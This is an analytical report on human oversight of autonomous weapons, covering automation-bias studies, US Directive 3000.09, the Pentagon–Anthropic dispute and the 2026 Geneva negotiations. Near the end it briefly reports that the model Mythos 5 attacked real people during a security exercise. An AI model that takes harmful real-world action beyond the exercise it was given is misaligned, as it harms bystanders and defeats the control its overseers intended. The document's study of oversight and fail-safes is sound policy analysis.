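The number of a machine's errors that people accept depends on the task and the person doing it. In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China, Russia and Japan. The samples represented each country's adults, except in Russia and China, where they represented only urban adults.

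Participants had to decide whether a pictured aircraft belonged to their own country's forces or an enemy's, using features such as wing and tail shape. After five practice rounds with feedback, they identified ten aircraft, with 10 or 7 seconds for each and some features partly or completely hidden. After each answer they usually received advice and could change their minds. The advice came from either an AI or a human analyst and was either right or wrong. The adviser was described as either extensively tested and trained or still in testing and training. These combinations made eight conditions. In a ninth, participants received no advice and could not change their answer.

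People changed their answer in 23% of the rounds with advice. They followed well-tested advisers more often than untested ones. They followed the human most often when the advisers were well tested, and the AI most often when they were untested. People who knew least about AI switched after its advice about 20% of the time, compared with 25% for those with a moderate background in AI and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think that a little knowledge makes people overconfident about what AI can do. People who had got all five practice aircraft wrong switched after AI advice more than 25% of the time, compared with 18% for those who had got all five right.

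Switching is an imperfect measure of automation bias because it includes people who took good advice and corrected a mistake. The experiment's main results therefore show who defers to an AI more often, but not who makes more errors as a result. Participants also had to answer before they saw any advice, whereas a Patriot operator sees the computer's label first. *Understanding the influence of design-related factors on human–AI teaming*, a study of face matching, cites preliminary evidence that deciding first makes people less likely to follow bad advice. If so, the aircraft task may understate automation bias at a real console.

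### Cadets and soldiers

In May 2025 a follow-up study gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's officer academy. *What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) compared them with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. It focused on the easier rounds, in which a careful participant could tell when the advice was wrong. The cadets switched to a wrong answer from the AI in 3.9% of trials, and the civilians in 9.0%. About half of these trials contained correct advice, which could not mislead anyone. For only the trials with wrong advice, the researchers' statistical model predicts 8.3% for cadets and 18.2% for civilians.

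These rates leave out people who had already made the same mistake as the AI and so had no reason to switch. If they were supervising a real weapon, they would approve its error too. In the practice rounds, cadets identified 77% of the aircraft correctly and civilians only 52%, barely better than guessing. If those figures also held in the test, the cadets would have let through roughly 23% + 8%, or 31%, of the AI's errors, and the civilians 48% + 18%, or 66%. If a machine erred in 1 of 100 attacks, the cadets would allow about 3 wrong attacks in 1,000 and the civilians about 7. This crude estimate suggests that people's own misidentifications weakened the check more than their deference to the AI did.

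Kahn and colleagues also measured *algorithm aversion*, the tendency to reject a machine's good advice, and reported it in about 45% of trials in both groups. That figure is probably too high. The number of trials they analysed is close to the total number of easy rounds with AI advice, so the analysis seems to include trials in which people kept a correct answer that the AI agreed with.

The cadets' better results may come from their training, but the study can't establish this because the civilians took the test in 2022, three years before the cadets, and the cadets knew more about AI. The experiment also measured only whether people followed wrong advice, not whether they would notice a problem without a prompt, as a supervisor on the loop must.

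In another experiment, for *Black Box Warfare* (2026), Ryan Shandler, Yahli Shereshevsky and Michael Gross built a replica of an AI system that recommends targets and tested it on 2,015 Israeli military personnel. The abstract, reproduced in Schneier's *AI for Military Support* (2026), reports strong evidence of algorithm aversion. Shereshevsky explains in *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026) that participants approved strikes more readily when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from the AI, especially if many civilians might die. The difference disappeared when participants received more detailed information.

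Shereshevsky stresses that this is a single study with clear limits. Still, it counts against the common assumption that soldiers rubber-stamp whatever a computer recommends. But a reviewer who is reluctant to approve recommendations isn't necessarily good at spotting the wrong ones. Suppose ten of 1,000 recommendations are wrong, and a reviewer rejects 30% of the 1,000 at random. Then 700 attacks go ahead, and about seven of them are mistakes. That is fewer mistaken attacks than without the reviewer, but 1 in every 100 attacks is still a mistake.

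*Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, by contrast, suggests that a human supervisor may not catch the error. In two simulations, participants distinguished enemies from civilian allies and then heard a robot's opinion, which was random. They followed it often enough to reduce their accuracy by about 20%. They were less willing to change "civilian" to "enemy" than the reverse, so a machine's bad advice may be less likely to cause a wrong attack than to prevent a right one.

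The two findings are compatible, because people can trust a machine less than they trust a colleague and still trust it too much. The Israeli study compared two sources of information, while the robot study compared people's answers before and after worthless advice. The robot study's comparison is closer to what a weapon's supervisor needs to do, although the Israeli study had more realistic participants and a more realistic task.

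### What the word "loop" leaves out

Wilson, Swana and colleagues (2026), in *Humanwashing*, object to the phrase "human in the loop". They compare it to greenwashing because it makes a system sound safe without explaining what the person does. In early robotics, the loop was an actual circuit in which sensors sent information to a controller, which sent instructions back to motors, and a person could join it. Wilson and colleagues argue that a decision-making system has no such circuit, and that the phrase blurs the difference between receiving information and controlling what happens.

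Their historical point applies better to software that recommends targets than to a gun like the Phalanx, whose self-correcting aim is a real loop. In both cases, the label is less informative than the practical questions they propose, which are who is involved, what those people can see, when they can intervene and whether intervening has any effect.

Wilson and colleagues also cite a review of more than a hundred studies, which found that people and AI together did worse than whichever of them was better alone. The combination lost accuracy where the AI was better and gained accuracy where it was not. Adding a person to an accurate machine therefore does not necessarily make it safer. But overall accuracy is not a weapon supervisor's only aim, and an army might accept a few more missed targets if the supervisor prevented attacks on friendly aircraft.

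A person can also veto only what the machine presents. In ordinary automation bias, a commander sees several options and gives too much weight to the recommended one. War on the Rocks (2026) distinguishes this from a "triage trap", in which the software has already removed the alternatives. If a system labels a track "missile" without showing that it could be a friendly jet, the operator has no reason to look for the jet.

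The number of recommendations also affects how long a supervisor can spend on each one. Shereshevsky imagines human analysts who find 100 targets a year and an AI system that finds 50 a day. He worries that the system would lead to far more destruction even if every target were lawful. It would also leave one person working an eight-hour day less than ten minutes to review each target. A reader's comment under Schneier's post quotes the Israeli study on reports that operators in Gaza approved suggestions from Lavender, an Israeli targeting system, in as little as 20 seconds. Kahn and colleagues consider the early reports of such hasty approvals likely to be wrong.

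Commanders may also have a personal reason to approve. The Modern War Institute at West Point notes that an officer who trusts their own judgement and is wrong may look reckless, while one who follows the AI can claim to have used the most advanced tool available. That incentive would make even officers who had noticed something odd less likely to overrule the machine.

### Proposals for a better check

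In *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, Wood and Rebera (2026) agree that being in or on the loop does not guarantee that a person can intervene. They want armed forces to train practical judgement, which they think no set of rules can replace. In one of their examples, an AI flags an unarmed person as a threat, and an operator sees on video that the person has no weapon. The operator needs judgement to interpret the video, but the video also provides evidence independent of the AI. The Saratoga's missile crew had no independent evidence, so better judgement would have done little for them.

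*Meaningful Human Command* (Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues, 2026) argues that the demand for human control leads to micromanagement. It favors having commanders set a machine's purpose and limits and let it act within them, much as they do with trusted subordinates. This preserves speed but moves the human decision earlier. If the commander's instructions are wrong about whether the operation is an exercise, every action that follows will be based on that error, and there may be no later approval at which someone could notice it.

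Other proposals concern the display. The Israeli experiment suggests that showing people more source data can make them evaluate recommendations more thoughtfully. Kahn and colleagues caution that simplistic or demanding explanations can increase misplaced trust, and they find that the most effective designs make people verify the output independently. For example, an operator could record a judgement before seeing the computer's label, although there would be no time to do so with a missile six seconds away. Warnings may also help. In *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, non-experts doing a simulated medical task were less likely to adopt an AI's mistakes after a warning. None of these measures would correct a false exercise status that also appears in the source data. To correct that, the operator needs a separate source, such as a telephone line to the organisers.

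An automatic limit can stop a machine even if no one notices its error. On 6 May 2010, automated trading helped drive the main American share index down by almost 10% in minutes, and regulators later introduced "circuit breakers" that halt trading when prices fall too fast. Scharre notes that they tripped more than 1,000 times on one day in August 2015. No regulator can halt a war, so he argues that armed forces must build their own fail-safes.

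A gun could stop after one burst, for example, and wait for a person's approval before firing at another target. This would protect the second aircraft even if the supervisor was still confused, though it would not save the first. In a real raid, waiting could let a missile through, and an enemy could use decoys to trigger the pause. In an exercise, where no real missile is expected, the organisers can set a much lower limit on how much the gun fires before it must wait.

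## The United States directive on autonomy in weapons

The US Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, already requires some automatic limits on autonomous weapons. Ash Carter, then deputy secretary of defense, signed it in November 2012, and Kathleen Hicks, a later deputy secretary, replaced it with a revised version in January 2023. The directive binds the whole department, including the armed forces, but it is department policy rather than law.

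### The version in force

On 5 June 2026 President Trump gave the department 90 days to update the directive and told it to review the text every year. He did so in the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI in national security generally. The 90 days ended on 3 September, but the department does not appear to have published a new version by early December, so the 2023 text seems to be the latest public one. The department could have finished a revision without releasing it, as it did with its targeting doctrine in April.

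The memorandum gives few clues about the changes. It calls for AI systems that "respect the chain of command" and are controllable, which it defines as meaning that people can monitor them and take corrective action. A human on the loop would satisfy that definition. The memorandum does not mention human judgment over the use of force, the central idea of the existing directive.

### What "appropriate levels of human judgment" means

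Under the 2023 text, autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons must be designed to let the people in charge of them apply "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive doesn't define "appropriate", and the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) notes that the requirement has lacked a clear definition. Allies use similarly vague wording. According to The Cove, an Australian Army website, British policy calls for "appropriate human oversight" and NATO's principles call for "appropriate levels of judgment and care".

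The directive does not require someone to approve every attack. The words "human in the loop" appear nowhere in the text, which sets out how officials can approve autonomous weapons. People often take the American phrase to mean that every attack needs human approval, and the Pentagon sometimes encourages this reading. In a statement that NDTV published in June 2026, an official said the department "ensures that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions". That may describe current practice with AI.

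People can exercise the human judgment before an attack. Before development starts, reviewers check that the design allows for it in the "planning and employment processes" for the weapon. A commander who sends a radar-hunting drone into a particular area for an hour, knowing what else is there, has exercised judgment even if nobody approves the individual attack. Whether that is enough depends on what counts as appropriate, and a reviewer could reasonably demand more human control over a drone hunting vehicles in a town than over a gun shooting at missiles above open sea.

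### Applying the rules to a misread exercise

The Department of Defense must test these weapons in realistic conditions against opponents who adapt, and look for unexpected behaviour. This mostly helps against identification errors. For example, a trial of Patriot with many friendly aircraft returning to base might have shown that its criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles were too broad.

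A technical clause on software changes comes closer to addressing mode errors. When engineers change a weapon's software after its first operational tests, testers must identify any new "operating state", or status the system can be in. The Pentagon's director of operational testing can order separate tests of each new state, and changes in how the weapon moves between states may require testing the whole system again. If a weapon has a training mode, such tests could reveal that it sometimes switches to live mode unintentionally, but they are less likely to reveal that a tired crew will forget which mode it is in.

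The directive requires a weapon to complete its attacks within a period and an area that match what the commander and operator intended, and within "other relevant environmental and operational constraints". These limits can reduce the harm from an identification error. Flight 1812 would have been safe if the Ukrainian missile had been unable to leave the closed area. But such limits would not have protected the Muavenet or the plane towing the Yugiri's target, because both were in the exercise area during the exercise. Limits on area protect bystanders better than participants, because an exercise puts friendly forces inside the permitted area. The "operational constraints" could include a ban on live fire during a drill, but someone would have to think of adding it.

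**Stopping or asking.** Under the directive, a weapon that can't keep within its limits must end the attack or get further input from the operator before continuing. This helps only if the weapon can detect the problem. If a machine treats a drill as a battle, every target may still fall within the permitted area and time, so nothing would trigger a stop. Asking also requires a person who knows the answer, and the sailor at the Saratoga's launcher could not reach one.

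The directive's rules on displays and controls address mode errors most directly. Trained operators must be able to see which actions are theirs and which the system will perform, how to switch functions on and off, and the system's status. A clear warning that Patriot would fire as soon as a launcher was ready might have saved the F/A-18 in 2003, if the tactical director at battalion headquarters could have seen it. However, a status display does not necessarily show whether an attack is real. NORAD's warning screens in 1979 could have been correctly labelled "live" while they showed simulated missiles.

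The directive requires the armed services to certify that operators have learned to use a weapon with appropriate judgment, and to review the training periodically so that operators and commanders understand what the weapon can and cannot do by itself. The training should reduce identification errors if it teaches crews to question the computer's output, which Patriot's rote drills did not do. The directive sets no minimum length for the training and no safety rules for drills, such as briefing the crew, saying "exercise" with each order or checking that a launcher cannot fire.

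**Preventing unintended engagements.** All these rules serve a general duty to make failures that could lead to unintended engagements less likely and less harmful. The directive counts human error and poor interaction between people and machines among these failures. But it requires only that the risk fall to "acceptable levels while meeting mission objectives". It gives no figure for an acceptable level, and the under secretary for research and engineering oversees the setting of minimum thresholds.

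The 2023 revision also changed the definition of an unintended engagement. The 2012 version, which FAS quotes, covered damage to people or objects that "human operators" did not intend to target. The sailor who fired at the Muavenet did intend to hit a ship, so the definition arguably did not cover his mistake. The current version replaces "human operators" with "commanders or operators", which fits the accident better because the officers intended only a simulated attack.

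### Where the directive mentions exercises

None of these provisions deals with whether a weapon is in an exercise or real combat. The directive refers to military exercises only in its glossary, which defines "fielding" as making a weapon available for operational use "rather than testing, exercises, or experiments". Some autonomous weapons need a second approval from senior officials before fielding, but a prototype can take part in an exercise before it has that approval, because such use is not fielding.

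This makes sense because the department needs to try weapons out with troops before deciding whether to field them. But troops in an exercise may then be close to a weapon that has not completed its checks. Their safety depends on the directive's general design and testing rules and on separate safety rules, such as those for firing ranges.

Before a weapon is fielded, reviewers must also confirm that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings, use and "data inputs" that could contribute to failures. This could cover part of the problem, since simulated data reaching a live display would be such a change. But the directive excludes systems that are not weapons, so it would not have applied to NORAD's warning computers. It also excludes autonomous cyber capabilities, so it probably would not cover an AI agent that attacks computer networks.

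*Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that software should itself count as a weapon system if it combines sensor data, selects targets and decides when to strike. This would extend the testing rules to more of the information crews rely on, though perhaps not to a system that only gives warnings. Just Security also calls for the pending update to tighten the directive's definitions, but argues that a complete overhaul is unnecessary.

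A short rule on exercise status could require designers to separate simulated data from the controls that fire the weapon, and to show the current mode at every station where someone can approve a shot. With such a display, the tactical action officer on the Saratoga might have seen that his crew was arming live missiles.

### The senior review and its exemptions

Three officials must approve an autonomous weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They must approve it again before fielding, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering. The reviewers check, among other things, that the weapon's design and planned use account for risks to anything that is not a target. Before fielding, they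 also need evidence that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly enough to correct unexpected behaviour. A substantial change to the software, mission or intended targets can require a new review.

Four groups of weapons don't need this review, although the general rules on design and testing still apply to them:

- semi-autonomous weapons that have no autonomous mode
- operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, or ships and vehicles with people on board, against sudden or massed attacks
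- operator-supervised weapons that defend remotely piloted or autonomous vehicles and vessels
- weapons that use only non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment

The deputy secretary of defense can also waive the review for other weapons in cases of urgent military need.

The second exemption applies to weapons used against "materiel", meaning equipment rather than people. It covers a supervised Phalanx on an American warship and probably a Patriot battery defending a base against missiles. The exemption depends on the intended target, but the accidents happened when weapons hit something else. The Patriot battery that shot down the Tornado was trying to hit a missile, which is materiel, but it killed two people.

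The short warning time is a good reason not to require a human in the loop, but it does not justify letting senior officials skip the check on risks to friendly aircraft. They could do that check years before any attack, without slowing the weapon's response.

Breaking Defense reported that the 2023 revision expanded the directive from 15 pages to 24 and added a flowchart for deciding which weapons need review and a working group to advise officials. Experts told the magazine that these changes clarified the review process but added no major new limits on developing autonomous weapons.

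### Faster approvals and less money for testing

In a January 2026 memo, the Pentagon announced that it would become an "AI-first" force. The Government Accountability Office looked at how ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects were following the department's responsible-AI guidelines. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes the results, which the office published in October. Of the ten officials surveyed, one from each project, four said their project's requirements did not match the guidelines, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor the system in use.

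Ten projects may not represent the rest, and some were at an early stage. The findings are still relevant to the directive, because it requires AI in weapons to follow the department's responsible-AI strategy and requires a monitoring plan before senior officials can approve fielding. The office that helps teach the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February, and GAO thought the Pentagon was unlikely to fill the others.

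The Arms Control Association reports that the Pentagon has also asked Congress to cut the budget of the director of operational testing by two-thirds. The director's office sets standards for realistic tests and decides when a new operating state needs a separate test. If Congress agrees, the directive's testing rules could stay the same while fewer people check compliance.

Hegseth has sped up approvals for weapons that shoot down or disable drones. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* describes an order he signed on 28 September. The services may not repeat a safety review of the same system for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. Lawyers should finish their reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information, and officials can grant interim approvals if tests indicate low or manageable risk.

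Hegseth's order tells commanders to weigh the risk of delay as well as the risk of using the weapon. Weighing both is reasonable when drones are attacking a base, but an exercise with many friendly drones carries different risks. It matters a great deal whether reviewers treat such an exercise as a new use of the weapon.

Hegseth also wants to bring the military's scattered drone programmes under a single Autonomous Warfare Command. Vincent (2026) reports in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* that the command is due to begin operating by 1 October 2027. The team planning it will try out a way of buying weapons that emphasises rapid testing and fielding, according to National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. A Senate proposal for a similar command would give it authority over operational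 tests, so the testers would know the weapons well but work for the organisation that wants to use them.

That proposal is part of a draft defence bill that the Senate Armed Services Committee approved in June. According to the Arms Control Association, the bill would also write the directive's review process into law. Weapons would need a way for operators to intervene, a fail-safe that allows manual control, and records of how the system selected its targets. The department would have to keep a database of failures, unintended behaviour and near misses.

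The database may be the most useful of these measures against mode errors. When a crew almost fires a live missile in a drill, there is no damage to investigate, so other crews may never hear about it. Congress had not settled the bill when Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform* reported on the negotiations in late November.

### The dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. They later failed to agree on how the military could use Anthropic's Claude models, according to Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic wanted assurances that nobody would use the models for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted to be able to use them for all lawful purposes. Since the directive allows autonomous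 weapons that pass its review, those purposes could include weapons with no human in or on the loop.

In March 2026 Hegseth designated Anthropic a risk to the military's supply chain under two laws. The Straits Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of AI startup Anthropic* describes the lawsuits that followed. In August a federal judge in San Francisco struck down one designation, finding that the government had unlawfully retaliated against the company for its views on AI safety. On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted Hegseth's concern that overly restricted models might shut down unexpectedly and cause military operations to fail. Anthropic said it was considering a further appeal.

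Trump's June memorandum addresses the same concern for all suppliers. It orders agencies to ensure that no company can disable a military AI system, or materially change it without the government's knowledge and approval. This removes one possible way to stop a system that mistakes an exercise for combat, but a company's staff would rarely be able to use it, because they would probably know less about the exercise than the crew and have even less time to act.

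Keeping a model out of autonomous weapons altogether would have more effect, because a model that does not control a weapon cannot fire it in a drill. Anthropic argues that AI is not yet reliable enough for such weapons. The July incident in which Mythos 5 attacked real people during a security exercise supports this, at least for tasks where a model must work out whether its targets are real. The Pentagon's strongest objection is that Anthropic's terms would have let a supplier rule out a use that the directive leaves to senior defence officials.

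### Flexible policy or firmer limits

Michael Horowitz, then responsible for the policy at the Pentagon, told Breaking Defense (2023) that the directive sets requirements for autonomous weapons but does not prohibit any particular weapon. This lets officials judge a ship's gun and a long-range drone by different standards. The revised targeting doctrine suggests that the speed of future warfare and opponents' progress in AI may require "completely autonomous systems", which a ban would rule out.

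Human Rights Watch (2023) calls for binding national law, an international treaty, more transparent reviews and fewer waivers. It also points out that the directive does not cover the CIA, which has used armed drones. The call for transparency is hard to dismiss, even for someone who favours flexible rules, because outsiders cannot tell whether requiring "appropriate" judgment imposes any real limit unless they can see which weapons passed the review and why.

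Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) worries that a hurried update could shorten testing or reduce commanders' ability to exercise judgment. In a letter to Hegseth a week after Trump's order, he asked how the department would limit the risks. One of his questions, according to his office, was how the new directive would prevent autonomous weapons from attacking American troops.

A law requiring a human in the loop would prevent a weapon from firing without approval, but it would not stop officers from approving a real launch by mistake, as they did on the Saratoga. It would still be harder to weaken than the directive, which a president can order the department to rewrite in 90 days.

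## The Geneva negotiations on autonomous weapons

A treaty would be harder to rewrite than the American directive, because no government could change it alone. States have discussed such a treaty for autonomous weapons in Geneva for more than a decade, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). The Turkish news channel Anews explains that this 1980 agreement restricts weapons that cause excessive suffering or strike indiscriminately. Its attached agreements, called protocols, cover particular weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. In 2026 the CCW's members agreed on what a text about autonomous weapons might contain, but not on whether it should be binding.

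### Decisions by consensus

The CCW has 128 member states, and any of them can block a decision by objecting. Every five years they hold a review conference to decide what the convention should do next. At the December 2021 conference, most wanted to start negotiating binding rules on autonomous weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Killer Robots* (2021) holds Russia, the United States, India and Israel mainly responsible for preventing this. The conference instead scheduled ten more days of talks for 2022.

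Consensus gives the countries that develop these weapons a veto over the rules, but it also means that they have agreed to any rules that are adopted. The states that want a treaty could negotiate one elsewhere, as others did with the treaties banning anti-personnel landmines and cluster munitions, but the United States, Russia and China have joined neither.

### The agreement of September 2026

In 2023 the members asked a group of government experts to draft "elements of an instrument" by consensus. The word "instrument" is deliberately open and could mean a treaty or a declaration with no legal force. The group met for 30 days over three years under a Dutch ambassador, Robert in den Bosch, who kept revising a draft known as the rolling text.

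The United Nations transcript *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties* dates the group's agreement to Friday 4 September, while Human Rights Watch's *UN talks on killer robots ends with calls for negotiations growing* (2026) puts it in the early hours of 5 September. The dates probably differ because In den Bosch proposed on the last day to "stop the clock", a diplomatic custom that would count the meeting as ending on Friday even if it ran past midnight.

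The late changes disappointed many participants. Le Poidevin reported that two diplomatic sources told Reuters the United States and Russia had proposed changes and deletions. Human Rights Watch says the final text dropped references to weapons' design and development, to ethics, and to predictability, reliability, explainability and traceability. Nicole van Rooijen, head of the campaign coalition Stop Killer Robots, said the text had been "substantially diluted in the last hours", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *States Reach Agreement at Autonomous Weapons Talks in Geneva*.

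The agreed definition is fairly broad. Shortly before the adoption, In den Bosch explained that it depends on what a weapon "is capable of" doing, whatever its designers built it for (United Nations transcript). A Patriot battery would therefore seem to count even when its crew has put it in semi-automatic mode. This is useful for preventing mode errors like the one in 2003, when the officer whose order led to the F/A-18 shooting was mistaken about that setting.

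The definition excludes weapons that attack a specific group of targets chosen by people, such as one enemy formation. It includes weapons that search for any object of a certain class, as the Harpy does with radars. The Saratoga's missiles would probably fall outside the definition because officers had picked the three ships, and NORAD's warning computers were not weapons.

### What the clauses would do in an exercise

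The expert group's draft of 18 December 2025 (GGE on LAWS, *Rolling text*, 2025) set out most of the measures that negotiators argued about in 2026. The draft does not mention military exercises, and neither do In den Bosch's and Human Rights Watch's summaries of the adopted text.

One clause in the December draft did concern training. States were not to make or acquire autonomous weapons that cannot be used lawfully, but they could keep a few for training and for developing countermeasures. The exception was presumably meant to help troops learn to defend themselves, but it would also have let armies use weapons that were unlawful in war in exercises near their own soldiers.

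On 3 September, In den Bosch removed the whole paragraph. He explained in the United Nations' *Group of Governmental Experts on Emerging Technologies* (2026) that some delegations rejected "shall" because it implied a treaty, while "should" risked weakening states' existing obligations. Austria, Brazil and Belgium regretted the deletion.

A more basic limitation is that the final version, according to Human Rights Watch, refers only to international humanitarian law, the law that governs armed conflict, whereas earlier drafts also covered other international law. The Muavenet, the Yugiri's target-towing plane and Flight 1812 were lost during peacetime exercises. A rule that people must control a weapon so that it complies with the law of war would hardly apply to such accidents. Similarly, the December draft required states to investigate incidents that might involve violations of that law,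 which would leave out most accidents in drills.

Some of the measures could still help, because a safeguard that engineers build into a weapon for war also works in an exercise.

The December draft said that a weapon must not significantly change its own mission parameters without human intervention. These parameters are the goals and limits people have given it. In early September, Human Rights Watch (2026) urged negotiators to keep an assurance that only a human can change them. If "exercise only" counted as a parameter, a weapon would not be allowed to start treating an exercise as a battle on its own, the way M-5 does, but someone would still have to set the parameter correctly.

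Before the adoption, Türkiye stated for the record that it understood this clause to allow autonomous functions, including self-protection, within parameters a person had already authorised. Self-protection is especially risky in an exercise because a realistic mock attack can trigger it.

States were also to restrict the kinds of targets a weapon could attack, where and how long it could operate, and how many attacks it could make autonomously. In an exercise, the limits on time and place have the same weakness as those in the American directive. A limit on the number of attacks is more helpful, because it could stop a weapon that treats the exercise as real combat after its first mistaken attack.

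To protect civilians, the draft also restricted autonomous weapons to military objects. This restriction would not have protected the Muavenet, because a friendly warship is also a military object.

The draft required that people be able to deactivate a weapon in time "and/or" that the weapon be able to destroy or disable itself. This wording would allow a weapon with a self-destruct mechanism but no off switch. Such a mechanism might have saved Flight 1812 by destroying the missile when it left the closed area, but the Saratoga's missiles hit the Muavenet despite having one.

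The December draft called for tests that included "realistic simulations" of a weapon's use. By the last session, the clause under discussion no longer included "realistic", and Australia and Mexico wanted it restored, according to the United Nations' transcript. Ukraine said simulations had to reproduce the actual circumstances of use. Britain wanted to require simulations only "when necessary", because other methods might show how a weapon would perform.

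Realistic simulations can reveal whether a weapon mistakes a returning friendly jet for a missile. They are less suited to finding mode errors, because a weapon that treats the simulation as real combat will behave just as the testers hope. To find such an error, testers would have to tell the weapon it is in an exercise and check that it doesn't fire, however convincing the attack looks.

Several states wanted autonomous weapons to be predictable but disagreed about how predictable. Australia, France and Singapore supported adding a qualifier such as "adequately". A predictable weapon can still treat an exercise as real combat. But because the Phalanx fires quite predictably at fast objects approaching its ship, the organisers of an exercise can keep friendly aircraft away from it.

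Traceability might have been more useful. Britain said the term usually means reconstructing an AI system's history, including where its data came from and how it reached its outputs. Investigators of NORAD's 1979 false alarm lacked such a record and never found out how the test data reached the live display. If data also carried a label showing their origin during operation, a crew could see at once that an attack came from a simulator. Britain thought "explainability" alone would make the clause clearer, but according to Human Rights Watch, the final text contains neither term. In den Bosch says the text still requires that people can understand a weapon's use and expected effects in different circumstances. Those circumstances could include exercises if reviewers consider them.

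The December draft says states should reduce the risk of "unintended engagements" by providing understandable controls and displays, clear instructions, and training in what the autonomous functions can and cannot do. This is the closest the draft comes to addressing the Saratoga's problem, but it does not say that displays should show whether an attack is simulated. It also says states should reduce automation bias "as much as possible", without explaining how.

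### Why states dispute "meaningful human control"

Campaigners want a treaty to require *meaningful human control* over the use of force. States have not agreed on a definition of the phrase, but it is meant to exclude purely nominal control. The people responsible for a weapon should understand it well enough to anticipate and limit what it does. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) calls users' practical understanding of a system a key component of such control.

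The Saratoga launch shows why campaigners insist on the word "meaningful" in "meaningful human control". People carried out every step towards the launch, but by the campaigners' standard nobody had meaningful control of the missiles.

The United States has opposed fixed formulas for human control for years, according to the Lieber Institute's *Human Responsibility Retained*. Reaching Critical Will's *CCW Report, Vol. 13, No. 3* records the American argument that "context-appropriate human judgment and control", a phrase used in the talks, is a new term and not a requirement of the law of war. American delegates also said that states interpret this and related phrases differently. The United States would rather spell out existing legal duties and practical ways to fulfil them. Its objection to vague wording is reasonable, but the Pentagon's own phrase, "appropriate levels of human judgment",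 is no more precise.

Wood, a philosopher at Hamburg University of Technology, objects that armies can sometimes permissibly use weapons that select and attack targets with no human input or oversight at the time. If human control can include decisions made before the launch, a commander who limits a weapon to a well-understood area may have enough control without watching each attack. In an exercise, that commander also has to distinguish correctly between what is real and what is simulated.

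The negotiators avoided the word "meaningful". The December draft used "context-appropriate human judgement and control", and the final text refers to "control and human judgment". Human Rights Watch had wanted "human" attached to both nouns. Greece also preferred the earlier wording, but accepted the change because the text made clear that humans exercise the control (United Nations transcript). UNODA (2026), the UN's disarmament office, lists a side event during the September session whose title included "the Retreat from 'Meaningful'".

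Türkiye stated that the new phrase creates no legal standard beyond existing law and does not require constant, direct control of a weapon. On that reading, a human on the loop, or perhaps a human who only planned the mission, could be enough.

### New prohibitions or existing law

The International Committee of the Red Cross wants a treaty that prohibits some autonomous weapons and restricts the rest. Its *Working paper submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) welcomed the July draft as a basis for negotiations but asked for two additions.

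The first addition would ban autonomous weapons that target people. The Red Cross finds it hard to imagine realistic combat in which such weapons would not seriously endanger civilians, or soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. It also fears that police forces and criminals would acquire them. The second addition would limit other autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature, such as tanks, missiles and warships. The Red Cross gives the example of a civilian bus that temporarily carries soldiers. A weapon sent to attack the bus might arrive after the soldiers have left and the bus has returned to civilian use.

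Stop Killer Robots takes a similar position. It wants to ban autonomous weapons that target people or that humans cannot meaningfully control, and to regulate the others.

Russia says it sees no convincing case for additional restrictions. It argues that the law of war already applies to autonomous weapons, that they could reduce harm in war, and that each state should decide how to keep them under human control. Türkiye does not want the group's work to become a basis for binding rules. The United States also considers existing law sufficient, as Reuters reported in an article published by ThePrint.

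This position has merit, because existing law already prohibits attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks with any weapon. National reviews can also examine secret technical details that a government would never show to a foreign inspector. During the September session, Ukraine pointed out that some states outside the main treaty requiring legal reviews of new weapons have effective procedures, while some members have none. Signing the treaty therefore does not guarantee good testing, but the comparison also suggests that leaving reviews to individual states produces very uneven results.

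Neither of the Red Cross's two additions would have prevented the exercise accidents, because the Sea Sparrow, the Phalanx and the S-200 were all built to attack objects, and most of what they hit by mistake was military. The Red Cross's support for realistic testing and predictable weapons is more relevant to these accidents, but the final text weakened at least the part on predictability.

Each armed force can write safety procedures for its exercises in far more detail than a treaty could, so national rules seem better suited to them in principle. But NORAD got its separate test site only after the false alarm, and the US Navy had no standard procedure for the Saratoga's drill. National testing also does less to protect foreign participants. The Saratoga hit a Turkish ship and the Yugiri shot down an American plane, so the victims depended on another navy's training and equipment. A common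 rule on showing and announcing exercise status would therefore be useful even to governments that oppose a wider treaty.

### The vote in New York and the conference in Geneva

By September, Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiating binding rules, including 70 of the CCW's 128 members, a majority. The UN General Assembly's First Committee, which deals with disarmament, took up the subject in October. According to Anews, 163 states supported a resolution calling for negotiations on an instrument. An earlier General Assembly resolution had only asked the CCW's members to complete the elements "with a view to future negotiations".

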